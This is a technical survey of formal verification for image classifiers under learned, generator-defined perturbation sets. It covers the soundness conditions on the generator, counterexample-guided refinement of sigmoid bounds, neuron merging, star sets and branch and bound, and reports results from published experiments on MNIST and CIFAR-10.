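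Lowering q reduces α but increases β. Suppose the code has eight numbers and training has made the KL terms negligible. For q = 0.9, α is about 3.7 and β is 1.05·√D. For q = 0.5, α falls to 2.7 and β rises to 1.41·√D. Reducing α to 0.5 would require a q of about nine in a million and raise β to about 330·√D, which guarantees almost nothing.

The theorem limits what the set can miss, but the set can still contain unrealistic images. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero for nearly all codes and rises to a height a in an interval of width 2/a². For a = 100, the worst error is 100 while the average is below 0.01, so training on the average would do little to remove it. A generator could likewise produce absurd images for a few codes. These would not invalidate a proof, but they could prevent one by supplying unrealistic counterexamples. The lighting generator had a similar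 problem at its full radius, where it began to cast dark shadows that hid objects in the scene. A scan generator with the same fault could hide a lesion that the classifier would still be required to report.

### From the generated image to the real one

The real scan x̃ is almost never in S(x) itself. A code of eight numbers can produce at most an eight-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of images, and because a real scan contains noise, it will rarely fall exactly on that surface.

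The two constants show what is missing. By assumption, some code z* has length at most α, and its image x* lies within β of x̃. If δ is at least α, then x* belongs to S(x) and the proof covers it. To reach x̃, the classifier must also give the correct answer everywhere within β of x*. Nobody knows z* in advance, so the classifier has to tolerate an error of this size around every generated image. A specification that carries over to the real scan is therefore:

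for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ and every e with ‖e‖ ≤ β, the classifier gives the correct answer for G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) + e, where δ ≥ α.

The four-pixel image shows why the extra error matters. Suppose a generator has learned to model the other device's effect as a brightness change that adds 0.05·z to every pixel. The other device actually produces 0.26, 0.44, 0.66, 0.84. The closest generated image is 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85, at z = 1, so α = 1 and β = √(4 × 0.01²) = 0.02. Every generated image scores −0.4, but the real image scores −0.36. If the classifier's cut-off were −0.38 instead of −0.3, a verifier could correctly prove the property for every brightness offset, and the classifier would still classify this healthy patient's real scan as a tumour.

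A proof for the generated images also covers images that differ from them by a small error, provided the margin is large enough. The toy score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, because its weights have length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. An error of 0.02 can therefore change the score by at most 0.04. With a cut-off of −0.3, all generated images have a margin of 0.1, so the proof still holds. With a cut-off of −0.38, the margin is only 0.02, which is too small for this bound to guarantee the result. For a real network, a verifier could similarly bound how fast the margin changes and require a margin larger than this bound times β, or it could treat e as an additional input.

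Either approach will be difficult if β is as large as Wong and Kolter's measurements suggest. They trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, to reproduce 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, at the highest severity. On test photographs, the closest generated image differed from the corrupted one by an average squared error of 0.005 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is a distance of about √(3,072 × 0.005) = 3.9. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains with a common pixel limit for these photographs, 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a distance of only 1.7. Allowing for the generator's error would therefore mean proving robustness over a larger region around each generated image than a standard pixel-limit specification requires around the original.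 The error might be smaller for milder changes.

### Which conditions published work checks

The learned set was first a training tool. Robey and colleagues train a classifier by minimising its average loss on the worst image that G can produce from each training image:

min over w of E[max over c of loss(G(x, c), y; w)],

where w stands for the classifier's weights, y for the correct label and E for the average over the training data. On photographs with simulated snow, frost and similar changes, this raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over other training methods. The inner maximum comes from a search, so the result is not a certificate, and neither α nor β enters into it.

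Robey and colleagues also learn G without pairs, by translating between two unlabelled collections of images. This would suit hospitals, which have plenty of unpaired scans. However, two hospitals' collections differ by site shift. If one hospital treats more tumours, the translator might learn to add tumours, which would change the correct label, a problem that paired scans avoid.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, used proof instead of search. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two latent codes, and checked every code on the straight line between them. The images generated from these codes show the head turning from one side to the other, so a classifier of attributes such as "bald" or "young" should give the same answers throughout. They proved that it did for 32 of the 40 attributes.

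As the generator's input moves along the straight line, its images trace a curved path. Many verifiers enclose this path in a convex shape, which must also contain the average of any two images on the path. If a bright spot moves from the left edge of an image to the right, the average of the first and last images has two faint spots, which the generator never produces. For this reason, two precise convex methods could prove nothing on handwritten digits. Mirman and colleagues instead follow the path as a chain of short segments and replace groups of small neighbouring segments with boxes to save memory.

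Mirman and colleagues' method can also measure a partial failure. When they added a moustache to one face, the classifier's answer for "no beard" stayed constant on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. These figures depend on both the generator and the classifier. They point out that one can check a classifier with a trusted generator, or a generator with a trusted classifier. If neither is trustworthy, a successful proof shows only that the two are consistent. Mirman and colleagues do not measure how far the generated heads are from photographs of the same person turning.

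*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) states part of the requirement as a lemma. Certification along a line of latent codes is sound exactly when the verifier is sound and the line includes the codes of all the changed images. This corresponds to δ ≥ α. The lemma has no counterpart to β because it equates each changed image with its code.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a general way to include neural networks in specifications, partly because verifiers often return counterexamples unlike any real data. Their example is a rule that a self-driving car's network must brake if a separate network recognises a stop sign in the camera image. For a medical classifier, such a rule could require the correct answer only on images that a second network classifies as plausible scans. This would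 filter out unrealistic counterexamples from a large pixel-limit set without a generator. But if the second network wrongly classifies a real scan as implausible, the proof does not cover that scan.

Xie and colleagues advise training the network in the specification on different data from the network under test, to avoid systematic errors, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply it. The advice applies to generators too. If the generator and the classifier learn from the same scans, neither will have learned from a scanner setting missing from those scans, and the verifier will not expose the classifier's weakness on that setting.

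Wong and Kolter come closest to checking the condition on δ. They set the radius to the length of the longest code among held-out pairs, which estimates α directly. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, this radius was 28, too large for their statistical certification method. Even at a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters of the codes, the method certified no test image. A smaller radius can exclude whole types of change, not just the more severe versions of each. A radius of 5 includes all the motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow. With a generator for scanners, a radius small enough to verify might exclude one manufacturer altogether. Wong and Kolter also measure the remaining distance to the changed images, but their certificates do not account for it.

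Wu and colleagues' verifier gives deterministic proofs but checks neither condition. Their tests use radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 with a code of eight numbers, whereas the theorem guarantees a nearby image only for radii of about 3. The radius needed in practice may be smaller, because a generator for a single change, such as tilting a digit, might use only one of its eight numbers. Even then, a radius of 0.5 would leave out most real changes, since only about 38% of a standard normal variable's values lie within 0.5 of zero. The specification also contains only the generated images, with no extra error allowed around them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice, and propose that people inspect the generated changes and the counterexamples.

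Held-out paired scans would provide a more direct test. The lengths of their codes would show how large δ must be, and the distance from each scan to the closest generated image would show how much error the classifier must tolerate. Later comparisons with real scans give some evidence about these distances.

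## Theory: abstraction, refinement and spurious counterexamples

Verifying a classifier over a learned perturbation set means reasoning about the generator and the classifier as a single network. The network's nonlinear units make this hard. Most of them are ReLUs, but image generators commonly end with a layer of sigmoid units, one for each pixel value. The sigmoid function σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, a convenient range for brightness. The generators that Wu and colleagues verify have 784 sigmoids for handwritten digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs.

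Reasoning exactly about that many curves is too slow, so verifiers start with an abstraction and refine it if it is too loose.

### Linear bounds

A linear bound is a straight line that stays above or below a unit's output for every input the unit can receive. Take a ReLU whose input v lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply v, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. In both cases a straight line describes the unit exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU's graph has a bend, and Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, give the usual bounds:

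λv ≤ r(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Its error is largest at the bend, where it is too high by −ul/(u − l).

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, explain how a verifier carries these lines through a network. It starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each layer with linear functions of the layer before. To get a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line for a unit with a positive coefficient and the upper line for one with a negative coefficient. At the input it arrives at

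margin ≥ w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c.

If each input can change by at most ε, the right-hand side can fall by at most ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), as in the four-pixel example.

These bounds preserve the connection between units that depend on the same input. In the earlier brightness example, the margin was 1 − 10·[r(t − 41.3) − 2r(t − 41.5) + r(t − 41.7)]. For t from 42 to 99, bounding the three ReLUs separately gave a lower bound of −1,139 on the margin. Linear bounds give the exact margin of 1, because all three ReLUs are positive over that range and the bracket is (t − 41.3) − 2(t − 41.5) + (t − 41.7) = 0.

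The bounds become loose when the range includes a bend. For t from 41 to 42, the upper lines of the first and third ReLUs are 0.7(t − 41) and 0.3(t − 41), and the lower line of the second is λ(t − 41.5). The bracket is therefore at most (t − 41) − 2λ(t − 41.5). With λ = 0, this expression can reach 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −9. With λ = ½, it is always 0.5, which raises the lower bound to −4. The margin's true minimum is −1. Verifiers adjust λ automatically to tighten the bound, but here no choice of λ raises it above −4.

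A sigmoid has no straight part, so a line is never exact over a whole range. The curve bends upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, and the point where the bending changes direction is the inflection point. For v from −2 to 2, the sigmoid rises from 0.119 to 0.881. One good lower bound is the line that passes through the right-hand end and touches the curve near v = −0.92:

σ(v) ≥ 0.473 + 0.204v.

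At v = 0 this line is at 0.473 and the curve is at 0.5. No other straight lower bound is higher there, because this line joins two points of the curve, one on each side of zero, and a valid lower bound cannot pass above either point.

### The refinement loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses the failures of an abstraction to decide where to tighten it. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, trace the method to a paper that Clarke, Grumberg, Jha, Lu and Veith published in 2000. For a network with sigmoids, the loop has four steps:

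1. **Abstract.** Replace each sigmoid with an upper and a lower line, and keep the ReLUs exact.
2. **Try to prove.** Ask a solver whether the abstraction allows any violation of the property. If it allows none, report "proved" and stop.
3. **Replay.** Otherwise, the solver returns a violation in the form of a value for every unit and every input. Run the real network on those inputs. If it also violates the property, report a real counterexample and stop.
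4. **Refine.** If the real network gives the correct answer, the counterexample is spurious. Tighten the abstraction so that it no longer allows these values, and return to step 2.

Wu and colleagues use Marabou, a solver that verifies piecewise-linear networks and returns counterexamples. Their published procedure compares the output assigned to each sigmoid with the true value, and if all of them agree, the counterexample is real. It has no separate step that replays the counterexample through the network. Adding one can save time, because the network may misclassify the image for that code even when some sigmoid outputs disagree. Both checks test only the network, so a real counterexample can still be an unrealistic image.

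Wu and colleagues support the loop with two theorems. The first is that the loop reports "proved" only if the property is true of the real network. This follows from the definition of a sound abstraction, provided that every abstraction in the loop is sound. The second theorem meets that condition by showing that when a sound abstraction yields a spurious counterexample, refinement produces another sound abstraction that excludes it.

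### Tightening the bounds on a sigmoid

Suppose the solver's counterexample gives a sigmoid the input p and the output q. The refinement step goes through the sigmoids one by one and skips those where q = σ(p). For each of the others, it adds a bound made of two straight segments that meet at the true point (p, σ(p)):

b(v) = σ(p) + L(v − p) for v ≤ p, and
b(v) = σ(p) + R(v − p) for v > p.

The new constraint requires the output to be at least b(v) if q is too low, and at most b(v) if q is too high. Since b(p) = σ(p), this rules out the false value q. Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to separate a false point from the curve when p lies strictly between l and u. The result holds for every S-shaped function, meaning a smooth, bounded function that never decreases and has one inflection point.

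The slopes L and R have to keep the bound on the correct side of the curve. For a false point that is too low, they depend on the position of the inflection point:

| Position | Left segment | Right segment |
|---|---|---|
| whole range left of the inflection point | tangent at p | the same tangent |
| whole range right of the inflection point | chord to the left end of the curve | chord to the right end |
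| range on both sides, p at the inflection point | tangent at p | chord to the right end |
| range on both sides, p further left | tangent at p | no steeper than the curve anywhere from p to u |
| range on both sides, p further right | steep enough to stay below the curve | chord to the right end |

A tangent stays below a curve that bends upwards, and a chord stays below one that bends downwards. In the last two rows, one segment must pass under both kinds of bend, so neither rule is enough. Wu and colleagues give simple formulas for these two segments and note that a numerical search could find tighter slopes. For a false point that is too high, the rules are mirrored.

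A single new bound is enough to exclude the counterexample, even if it is inconsistent with hundreds of sigmoids. Adding a bound for each of them might slow the solver, while adding only one per round might require many more rounds. Wu and colleagues therefore add at most m = 30 bounds in the first round and multiply the limit by k = 2 after each round. After five rounds the limits add up to 930, more than the number of sigmoids in their digit generator. They hope the loop finishes much earlier because most sigmoids don't affect the proof.

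### A worked example with two pixels

For example, a generator might have one control, z, between −2 and 2, and output two pixels, σ(z) and σ(−z). Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the pixels always add up to 1. A toy classifier adds them and gives the correct answer if the sum is above 0.95. It is therefore correct for every z, with a margin of 0.05.

The linear bounds allow the first pixel to be as low as 0.473 + 0.204z and the second as low as 0.473 − 0.204z. The z terms cancel in the sum, which is 0.9454 before rounding, so the abstraction allows a violation at every value of z. Suppose the solver returns z = 0 with both pixels at 0.473. At that z, the real generator produces 0.5 and 0.5, which total 1, so the counterexample is spurious.

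Both sigmoids have input 0, the inflection point, and their outputs there differ from the assigned values. To the left of 0, each new bound is the tangent, with slope 0.25. To the right, it is the chord to the end of the curve, with slope (0.881 − 0.5)/2 = 0.19. At z = 0, each pixel must now be at least 0.5.

That removes the counterexamples near the middle but not those near the ends. As z increases, the bound on the first pixel follows the chord, 0.5 + 0.19z, while the new bound on the second pixel falls as 0.5 − 0.25z. From about z = 0.59, the original line gives a higher bound on the second pixel than the new one. The lowest allowed sum drops below 0.95 at about z = 1.66 and returns to 0.945 at z = 2. The same happens for negative z.

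Suppose the solver next returns z = 2, with the first pixel at 0.881 and the second at 0.065. The first value is correct, so the refinement step skips that sigmoid. The second should be 0.119. Its input, −2, is at the end of the range, so only a right segment is needed. The tangent there has slope 0.105 and lies below the whole curve, so it gives the lower bound 0.119 + 0.105(2 − z). A third round does the same for the first pixel at z = −2.

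| Stage | Lowest sum at z = 0 | Lowest sum for z ≥ 0 | Lowest sum for z ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original lines | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| after round 1, at z = 0 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| after round 2, at z = 2 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| after round 3, at z = −2 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

The lowest sum that the abstraction allows is now 0.953, at about z = 1.45 and z = −1.45. This is above 0.95, so the solver finds no violation, which proves the property. The three rounds added four bounds.

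No other straight bound on either pixel could have removed the first counterexample, because the original line was already as high as possible at zero. The new bound therefore needed its kink, but the solver now has to consider the two sides of the kink separately. A bound on both pixels together could avoid this work, since the single equation "first pixel + second pixel = 1" is enough to prove the property. PRIMA, which Wu and colleagues also try as a starting abstraction, bounds groups of units jointly for a similar reason.

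### Why the loop may never finish

The theorems guarantee that each round removes the counterexample just found, but not that the loop ends, because z can take infinitely many values and another spurious counterexample may always remain.

This happens if we change the property in the example to require that the two pixels add up to at least 1. The property still holds for every z, but with no margin. After any number of rounds, the lower bound on each pixel consists of finitely many straight segments, which can touch the curve at only finitely many points. Everywhere else the bounds are slightly too low, so the abstraction allows a sum slightly below 1. The solver will always find another violation, which will always turn out to be spurious when checked on the real network. In practice the verifier reaches its time limit and returns "unknown", as it also does when a proof needed only one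 more round.

A network that contains only ReLUs avoids this problem because a ReLU has just two straight pieces. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a loop that starts with loose bounds on every ReLU whose state is undecided. When a spurious counterexample violates the exact function of some of these units, the loop replaces the bounds on violated units with that function. Exact units stay exact, so the loop takes at most as many rounds as there are undecided ReLUs. Once every unit is exact, the abstraction is the network itself, and any counterexample is real. The last rounds can be as hard as the original problem, so they may still be too slow to complete.

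### Merging units and splitting them again

A different kind of abstraction makes the network smaller. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2020), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge several ReLU units into one and split them again if the result is too loose. They consider networks with a single output y that must not exceed a limit. For a classifier, y could be a wrong category's score minus the correct category's. The smaller network must never give a lower y than the original, so that any limit proved for the smaller network also holds for the original.

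Merging arbitrary units would not ensure this, because raising one unit may increase y while raising another reduces it. Elboher and colleagues first rewrite the network so that raising any given hidden unit always pushes y in one direction. They copy a unit where necessary and divide its outgoing connections among the copies, so that all outgoing weights of a copy have the same sign. This creates up to four copies of each unit but does not change the network's output.

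Units of the same type in the same layer can then merge. If raising them increases y, the merged unit takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights. If raising them reduces y, it takes the smaller incoming weight instead. In one of their examples, part of the network computes

y = 8r(4x₁ − x₂) + 4r(2x₁ − 3x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are never negative. Merging the two units gives 12r(4x₁ − x₂), which is at least as large. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and that y must not exceed 45. The original network never goes above 40, but the merged one reaches 48 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. This counterexample is spurious, and splitting the merged unit restores the original formula and the proof.

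When there are many merged units, the verifier has to choose which one to split. Elboher and colleagues run both networks on the spurious counterexample. For each original unit, they multiply the change in an incoming weight by the difference between the unit's value and the merged unit's value, and they separate the unit with the largest product. This loop always ends if each solver call does, because finitely many splits restore the original network.

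The tests used 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. On 90 problems with a limit of 20 hours each, Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. On 900 problems about small changes to the input, it solved 893 alone and 805 with merging, although merging was far faster on the problems that both versions solved (a median of 0.026 seconds instead of 15). Merging did not always make the network smaller. In the first test, the merged networks on which Marabou solved the problem had 385 units on average, compared with 310 in the originals, because the method starts by copying units.

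Liu and colleagues reduce the copying to at most two copies per unit and add a second way to simplify, called freezing, which replaces a unit with its highest possible value if raising it increases y, or with its lowest if raising it reduces y. In their example, the original output for one input is 5. Merging two units raises it to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7. Freezing should work especially well on small perturbation sets, where many units hardly vary.

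Liu and colleagues show that merging pairs of units in two neighbouring layers can produce different networks depending on which pair is merged first. Undoing these steps in the wrong order could therefore give a network that no longer overestimates y, and a proof about that network would not apply to the original. To prevent this, they record the dependencies between steps and undo a step only when no remaining step depends on it. Their tool was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the earlier merging method, and their tests included classifiers for digits and small photographs.

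*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the verification toolbox CORA, whose abstraction-refinement extension also replaces a network with a smaller model and enlarges it when necessary. Elboher's and Liu's merging methods both assume that the network uses only ReLU units, so a generator whose last layer uses sigmoids would need either an extension of the theory or separate treatment of that layer.

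### Refinement on star sets

Some verifiers follow the whole set of possible images through the network, layer by layer. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, represent the set as

c + a₁v₁ + … + a_m v_m,

where c is a central image, v₁ to v_m are fixed images of the same size, and the numbers a₁ to a_m satisfy a list of linear inequalities. They call this an ImageStar, a form of star set.

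When the smooth pattern B is fixed, the bias-field formula fits this form exactly. The changed image is x(p) − s·x(p)B(p), so the central image is the original scan, the only fixed image is −x(p)B(p), and the only number that varies is the field's strength s. A convolution, the weighted local sum at the core of most image classifiers, turns one ImageStar into another without loss of accuracy. The verifier applies it to the central image and to each fixed image and leaves the inequalities unchanged, so the whole set still depends on the same s.

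The difficulty comes from nonlinear layers. When a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, the verifier can split the set into two exact sets, one for each case. It can instead keep one set, add a variable for the ReLU's output, and describe the ReLU by a triangle bounded by "output ≥ 0", "output ≥ input" and the upper bound given earlier.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, poses the same choice. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a region contains the values 4 + a and 3, with a between −2 and 2. The first value is the largest if a ≥ −1 and the second if a ≤ −1, so an exact analysis needs two sets. A layer with only four output pixels, each with four candidates for the maximum, could need 4⁴ = 256 sets.

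*Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) uses counterexamples to choose which ReLUs to split. The tool approximates every ReLU with a triangle. If the proof fails, it searches for an input that comes close to the apparent violation, estimates how much each unit matters for that input, and combines this with the area of the unit's triangle. It then splits six units and tries the proof again.

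The two versions guided by counterexamples did worse than the tool's existing method, which also split six units. On nine problems with true properties, the existing method proved all nine. The guided versions ran ten times on each problem, because their search is random, and succeeded in 58 and 55 of the 90 runs. Demarchi and Guidotti suggest that the existing method did better because it accounts for the splits in earlier layers when it chooses a unit in each layer. The guided versions chose all six units at once, from an analysis that was out of date after the first split. They also refined only once, so the test does not show how a full loop would have performed.

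### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases without changing the network. In the brightness example for t from 41 to 42, the best linear bound on the margin was −4, which neither proves the property nor gives a counterexample. A natural place to split is the bend of the second ReLU, at t = 41.5. For larger t, the first two ReLUs are exactly linear, and the upper line of the third is 0.6(t − 41.5). The bracket is then at most 0.2 − 0.4(t − 41.5), which has its highest value, 0.2, at t = 41.5. The new bound on the margin is −1. Running the real network at t = 41.5 also gives −1, so a single split found a real counterexample.

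A network with n undecided ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases, so the order of the splits matters. Common rules favour units with a wide input range or a large average effect on the result. Li and colleagues argue that branch and bound should work as a CEGAR loop and use the spurious counterexample to choose its splits. Finding one takes almost no extra computation, because the verifier has already computed a linear lower bound on the margin. This bound is lowest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit.

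Their example compares two ReLUs with equal influence on the output. Unit A has inputs from −2 to 18 and unit B from −4 to 4. A rule based on the width of the input range would split A, as would one based on the area of the triangle, which is 18 for A and 8 for B. But suppose the spurious counterexample gives A the input 8 and B the input 0. The upper line for A is at 9, only 1 above the true output, while the line for B is at 2 and the true output is 0. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error at the point where the proof failed. Li and colleagues report that choosing splits this way reduced the number of cases and the running time on digits and small photographs. Demarchi and Guidotti's weaker results may partly reflect how they obtained their counterexamples, since a random search near a violation might not find the point where the bound is lowest.

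Sigmoids and other curved functions have no sharp bend at which to split. Shi and colleagues extend branch and bound to them in a framework called GenBaB, which is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. GenBaB can split a unit's input range at any point. The best point is the one that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the split. For a sigmoid with inputs from −2 to 2, splitting at 0 reduces the area from about 0.218 to 0.163, if the verifier uses tangents at the middle of each half. Computing the best point during a proof would be slow, so GenBaB does this in advance for many possible ranges and looks up the closest one.

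GenBaB chooses which unit to split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the final bound. It reuses linear bounds it already computed, so the estimate takes little computation. It also handles operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. On a network whose units compute sine functions, GenBaB raised the share of proved cases from 4% to 60%.

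In the two-pixel example, splitting the range of z at 0 replaces the added bounds. On the half from 0 to 2, the first pixel is at least 0.5 + 0.19z, from the chord, and the second is at least 0.269 + 0.197(1 − z), from the tangent at the middle of its range. The sum of these bounds is lowest at z = 2, where it is 0.953. The other half is the mirror image, so a single split proves the property that took three rounds of refinement. But if the required sum is exactly 1, splitting never finishes either, because a shorter piece of a sigmoid is still curved.

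### Choosing between the methods

Splitting works well in that example because there is only one control. It should also suit a formula for haze or a bias field with one or two controls. With the eight-number codes that Wu and colleagues use, halving the range of every number once gives 256 cases, and halving each range again gives 65,536. Splitting the values of individual pixels is infeasible for any realistic image. In those problems the verifier has to split units inside the network instead, and a good method for choosing which units to split helps.

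Refining sigmoids makes most sense when a generator has hundreds of them but only a few prevent the proof. Starting with detailed bounds on all of them would give the solver work that the proof may not need. Wu and colleagues certified larger sets with the refinement loop than with fixed linear bounds, although each round makes the next query harder. Their solver ran on CPUs, whereas GenBaB can bound many cases at once on a GPU. This favours branch and bound when the linear bounds are nearly good enough and many easy cases remain.

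Merging helps most when a network has many similar units and the property holds by a wide margin. If the margin is small, the refinement loop may have to undo most of the merging and end up with a network larger than the original. If the property is false, searching directly for a misclassified image before trying abstraction is often the quickest way to settle the question.

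## Experiments verifying classifiers against learned image changes

Wu and colleagues ran the main test of counterexample-guided refinement on learned perturbation sets, verifying small classifiers of handwritten digits and colour photographs. A doctoral thesis by Robey, a co-author, reports the same experiments and numbers, so it adds no independent evidence.

### The networks and the image changes

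The digits come from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. The photographs come from CIFAR-10 and have 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels. Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator, with a code of eight numbers, for each kind of change, such as shear (a sideways slant), rotation or fog.

All the networks are small. The larger digit generator has 400 ReLUs in one hidden layer before its sigmoids. The largest digit classifier has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs. The photograph generators have 4,096 ReLUs, but the classifiers they feed have only two convolutional layers of three filters each and a layer of 25 units. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that popular image classifiers such as ResNet are larger and attribute the size limit to the existing solvers their loop calls.

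### Three verifiers on the same images

The main experiment compares three ways of proving the same specifications. "Bounds only" carries linear bounds through the generator and the classifier without splitting cases. "Branch and bound" keeps the linear bounds on the sigmoids but uses the solver Marabou to handle the ReLUs exactly by splitting them into cases. "CEGAR" adds the refinement loop for the sigmoids.

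For each image, Wu and colleagues raised the radius δ, the greatest allowed length of the code, in steps of 0.02. Each attempt could take up to 20 minutes on an eight-thread processor. The table gives the average certified radius over the first 100 test images that the classifier got right. The times are averages for the proof at the largest radius each verifier certified. The change is shear for digits and fog for photographs.

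| Generator | Classifier | Bounds only | Branch and bound | CEGAR | Refinement rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 200 hidden units | 32 + 32 units | 0.104 | 0.139 (7.8 s) | 0.157 (84.1 s) | 1.5 |
| Digits, 400 | 32 + 32 | 0.080 | 0.106 (20.4 s) | 0.118 (114.8 s) | 1.0 |
| Digits, 200 | 64 + 32 | 0.102 | 0.136 (16.4 s) | 0.150 (120.6 s) | 1.2 |
| Digits, 400 | 64 + 32 | 0.081 | 0.112 (60.8 s) | 0.121 (191.6 s) | 0.8 |
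| Digits, 200 | 128 + 64 | 0.099 | 0.135 (41.3 s) | 0.146 (186.9 s) | 1.0 |
| Digits, 400 | 128 + 64 | 0.082 | 0.116 (75.7 s) | 0.122 (163.3 s) | 0.6 |
| Photographs, 1 × 1 filters | smaller | 0.219 | 0.273 (33.5 s) | 0.287 (140.8 s) | 4.5 |
| Photographs, 3 × 3 filters | smaller | 0.131 | 0.180 (13.7 s) | 0.194 (112.5 s) | 3.1 |
| Photographs, 1 × 1 filters | larger | 0.176 | 0.242 (16.0 s) | 0.253 (57.7 s) | 1.6 |
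| Photographs, 3 × 3 filters | larger | 0.120 | 0.154 (7.9 s) | 0.172 (140.2 s) | 3.3 |

CEGAR certified the largest average radius for all ten pairs of networks, but most of its improvement over bounds alone came from splitting the ReLUs. Branch and bound raised the average radius by 25–41%. Refinement raised it by a further 5–13%, or 0.006–0.018, which is less than one step of the search.

Many of the proofs needed few or no rounds of the refinement loop. For the largest digit networks, proofs at the largest certified radius averaged 0.6 rounds, so at least 40% of them needed no refinement. Proofs for the photographs took more rounds, and the number varied widely. One pair averaged 4.5 rounds with a standard deviation of 9.2.

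The average time for the first pair rose from 7.8 to 84.1 seconds, but these times are not directly comparable because CEGAR was usually proving a larger radius. They also exclude the failed attempt at the next radius, which could take the full 20 minutes.

Radii are comparable only within a row. Each generator multiplies its codes by a learned spread, σ(x), so the same δ can allow a larger change with one generator than with another. The table therefore doesn't show that classifiers withstand fog better than shear, or that a larger generator makes a classifier less robust.

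Wu and colleagues also tested whether the verifier could skip the loop and start with detailed bounds. They gave every sigmoid in the digit generators an upper and a lower bound made of two or three straight segments. For five of the six pairs, the average certified radius was smaller than with branch and bound using single straight lines. For the first pair, it was 0.137, compared with 0.139 for the single lines and 0.157 for CEGAR. Detailed bounds on all 784 sigmoids evidently took the solver more time than they saved, which supports adding them only where a spurious counterexample shows they are needed.

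The loop's settings seem to matter less. Of six combinations tried on 20 problems, the one Wu and colleagues adopted solved all 20 and three others solved 19. This small advantage may be partly circular, because each problem used the largest radius already proved for that image.

Refinement sometimes helped more on classifiers built from sigmoids, tested with ordinary pixel limits and no generator. Starting from PRIMA's joint bounds on groups of units, it raised the number of proofs on four such networks from 52 to 65, 57 to 96, 65 to 75 and 56 to 63. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 29 of 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition, and running the refinement loop on the other six proved one more.

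### Larger perturbation sets

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues fixed the radius and counted how many proofs succeeded. They used the digit networks with 400 generator units and 128 + 64 classifier units, and the photograph networks in the last row of the table above. They again took the first 100 correctly classified images for each change and allowed 20 minutes per proof.

| Images | Change | Proved at δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
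|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits | blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Photographs | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs | brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs | contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Photographs | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

As the radius grows, the number of successful proofs falls slowly for brightness, contrast and blur, but drops almost to zero for shear, rotation, scale and fog. The slower decline may be encouraging for scanners, which often alter brightness and sharpness, but the experiment doesn't test changes that affect tissues differently. An MRI setting can brighten one tissue relative to another, whereas the software's contrast change treats the whole image alike.

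A proof can fail because the classifier gets a plausible image wrong, because it gets an unrealistic generated image wrong, or because the verifier runs out of time. The published counts don't separate these cases, but the running times suggest that few of the failures for shear at δ = 0.5 were timeouts. The verifier proved nothing at that setting, and its average time was 136 seconds. If that average covers all 100 images, at most 11 can have used the full 20 minutes. The verifier must have stopped early on the rest, in most cases probably because it had found a generated image that the classifier gets wrong. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of these generated images were unrealistic.

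### Four ways of training the classifier

Wu and colleagues then asked whether the training method changes how much a verifier can prove. They trained the same digit classifier in four ways:

- Ordinary training minimises the average error on unchanged digits.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that predict the label equally well across different sources of training data.
- Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) trains on the worst pixel changes that a short search can find, here up to 0.3 per pixel.
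- Model-based dataset augmentation (MDA) trains on images from the shear generator itself.

They measured accuracy on the whole test set before and after the shear generator altered it. For each classifier, they then tried to verify the first 500 digits it classified correctly.
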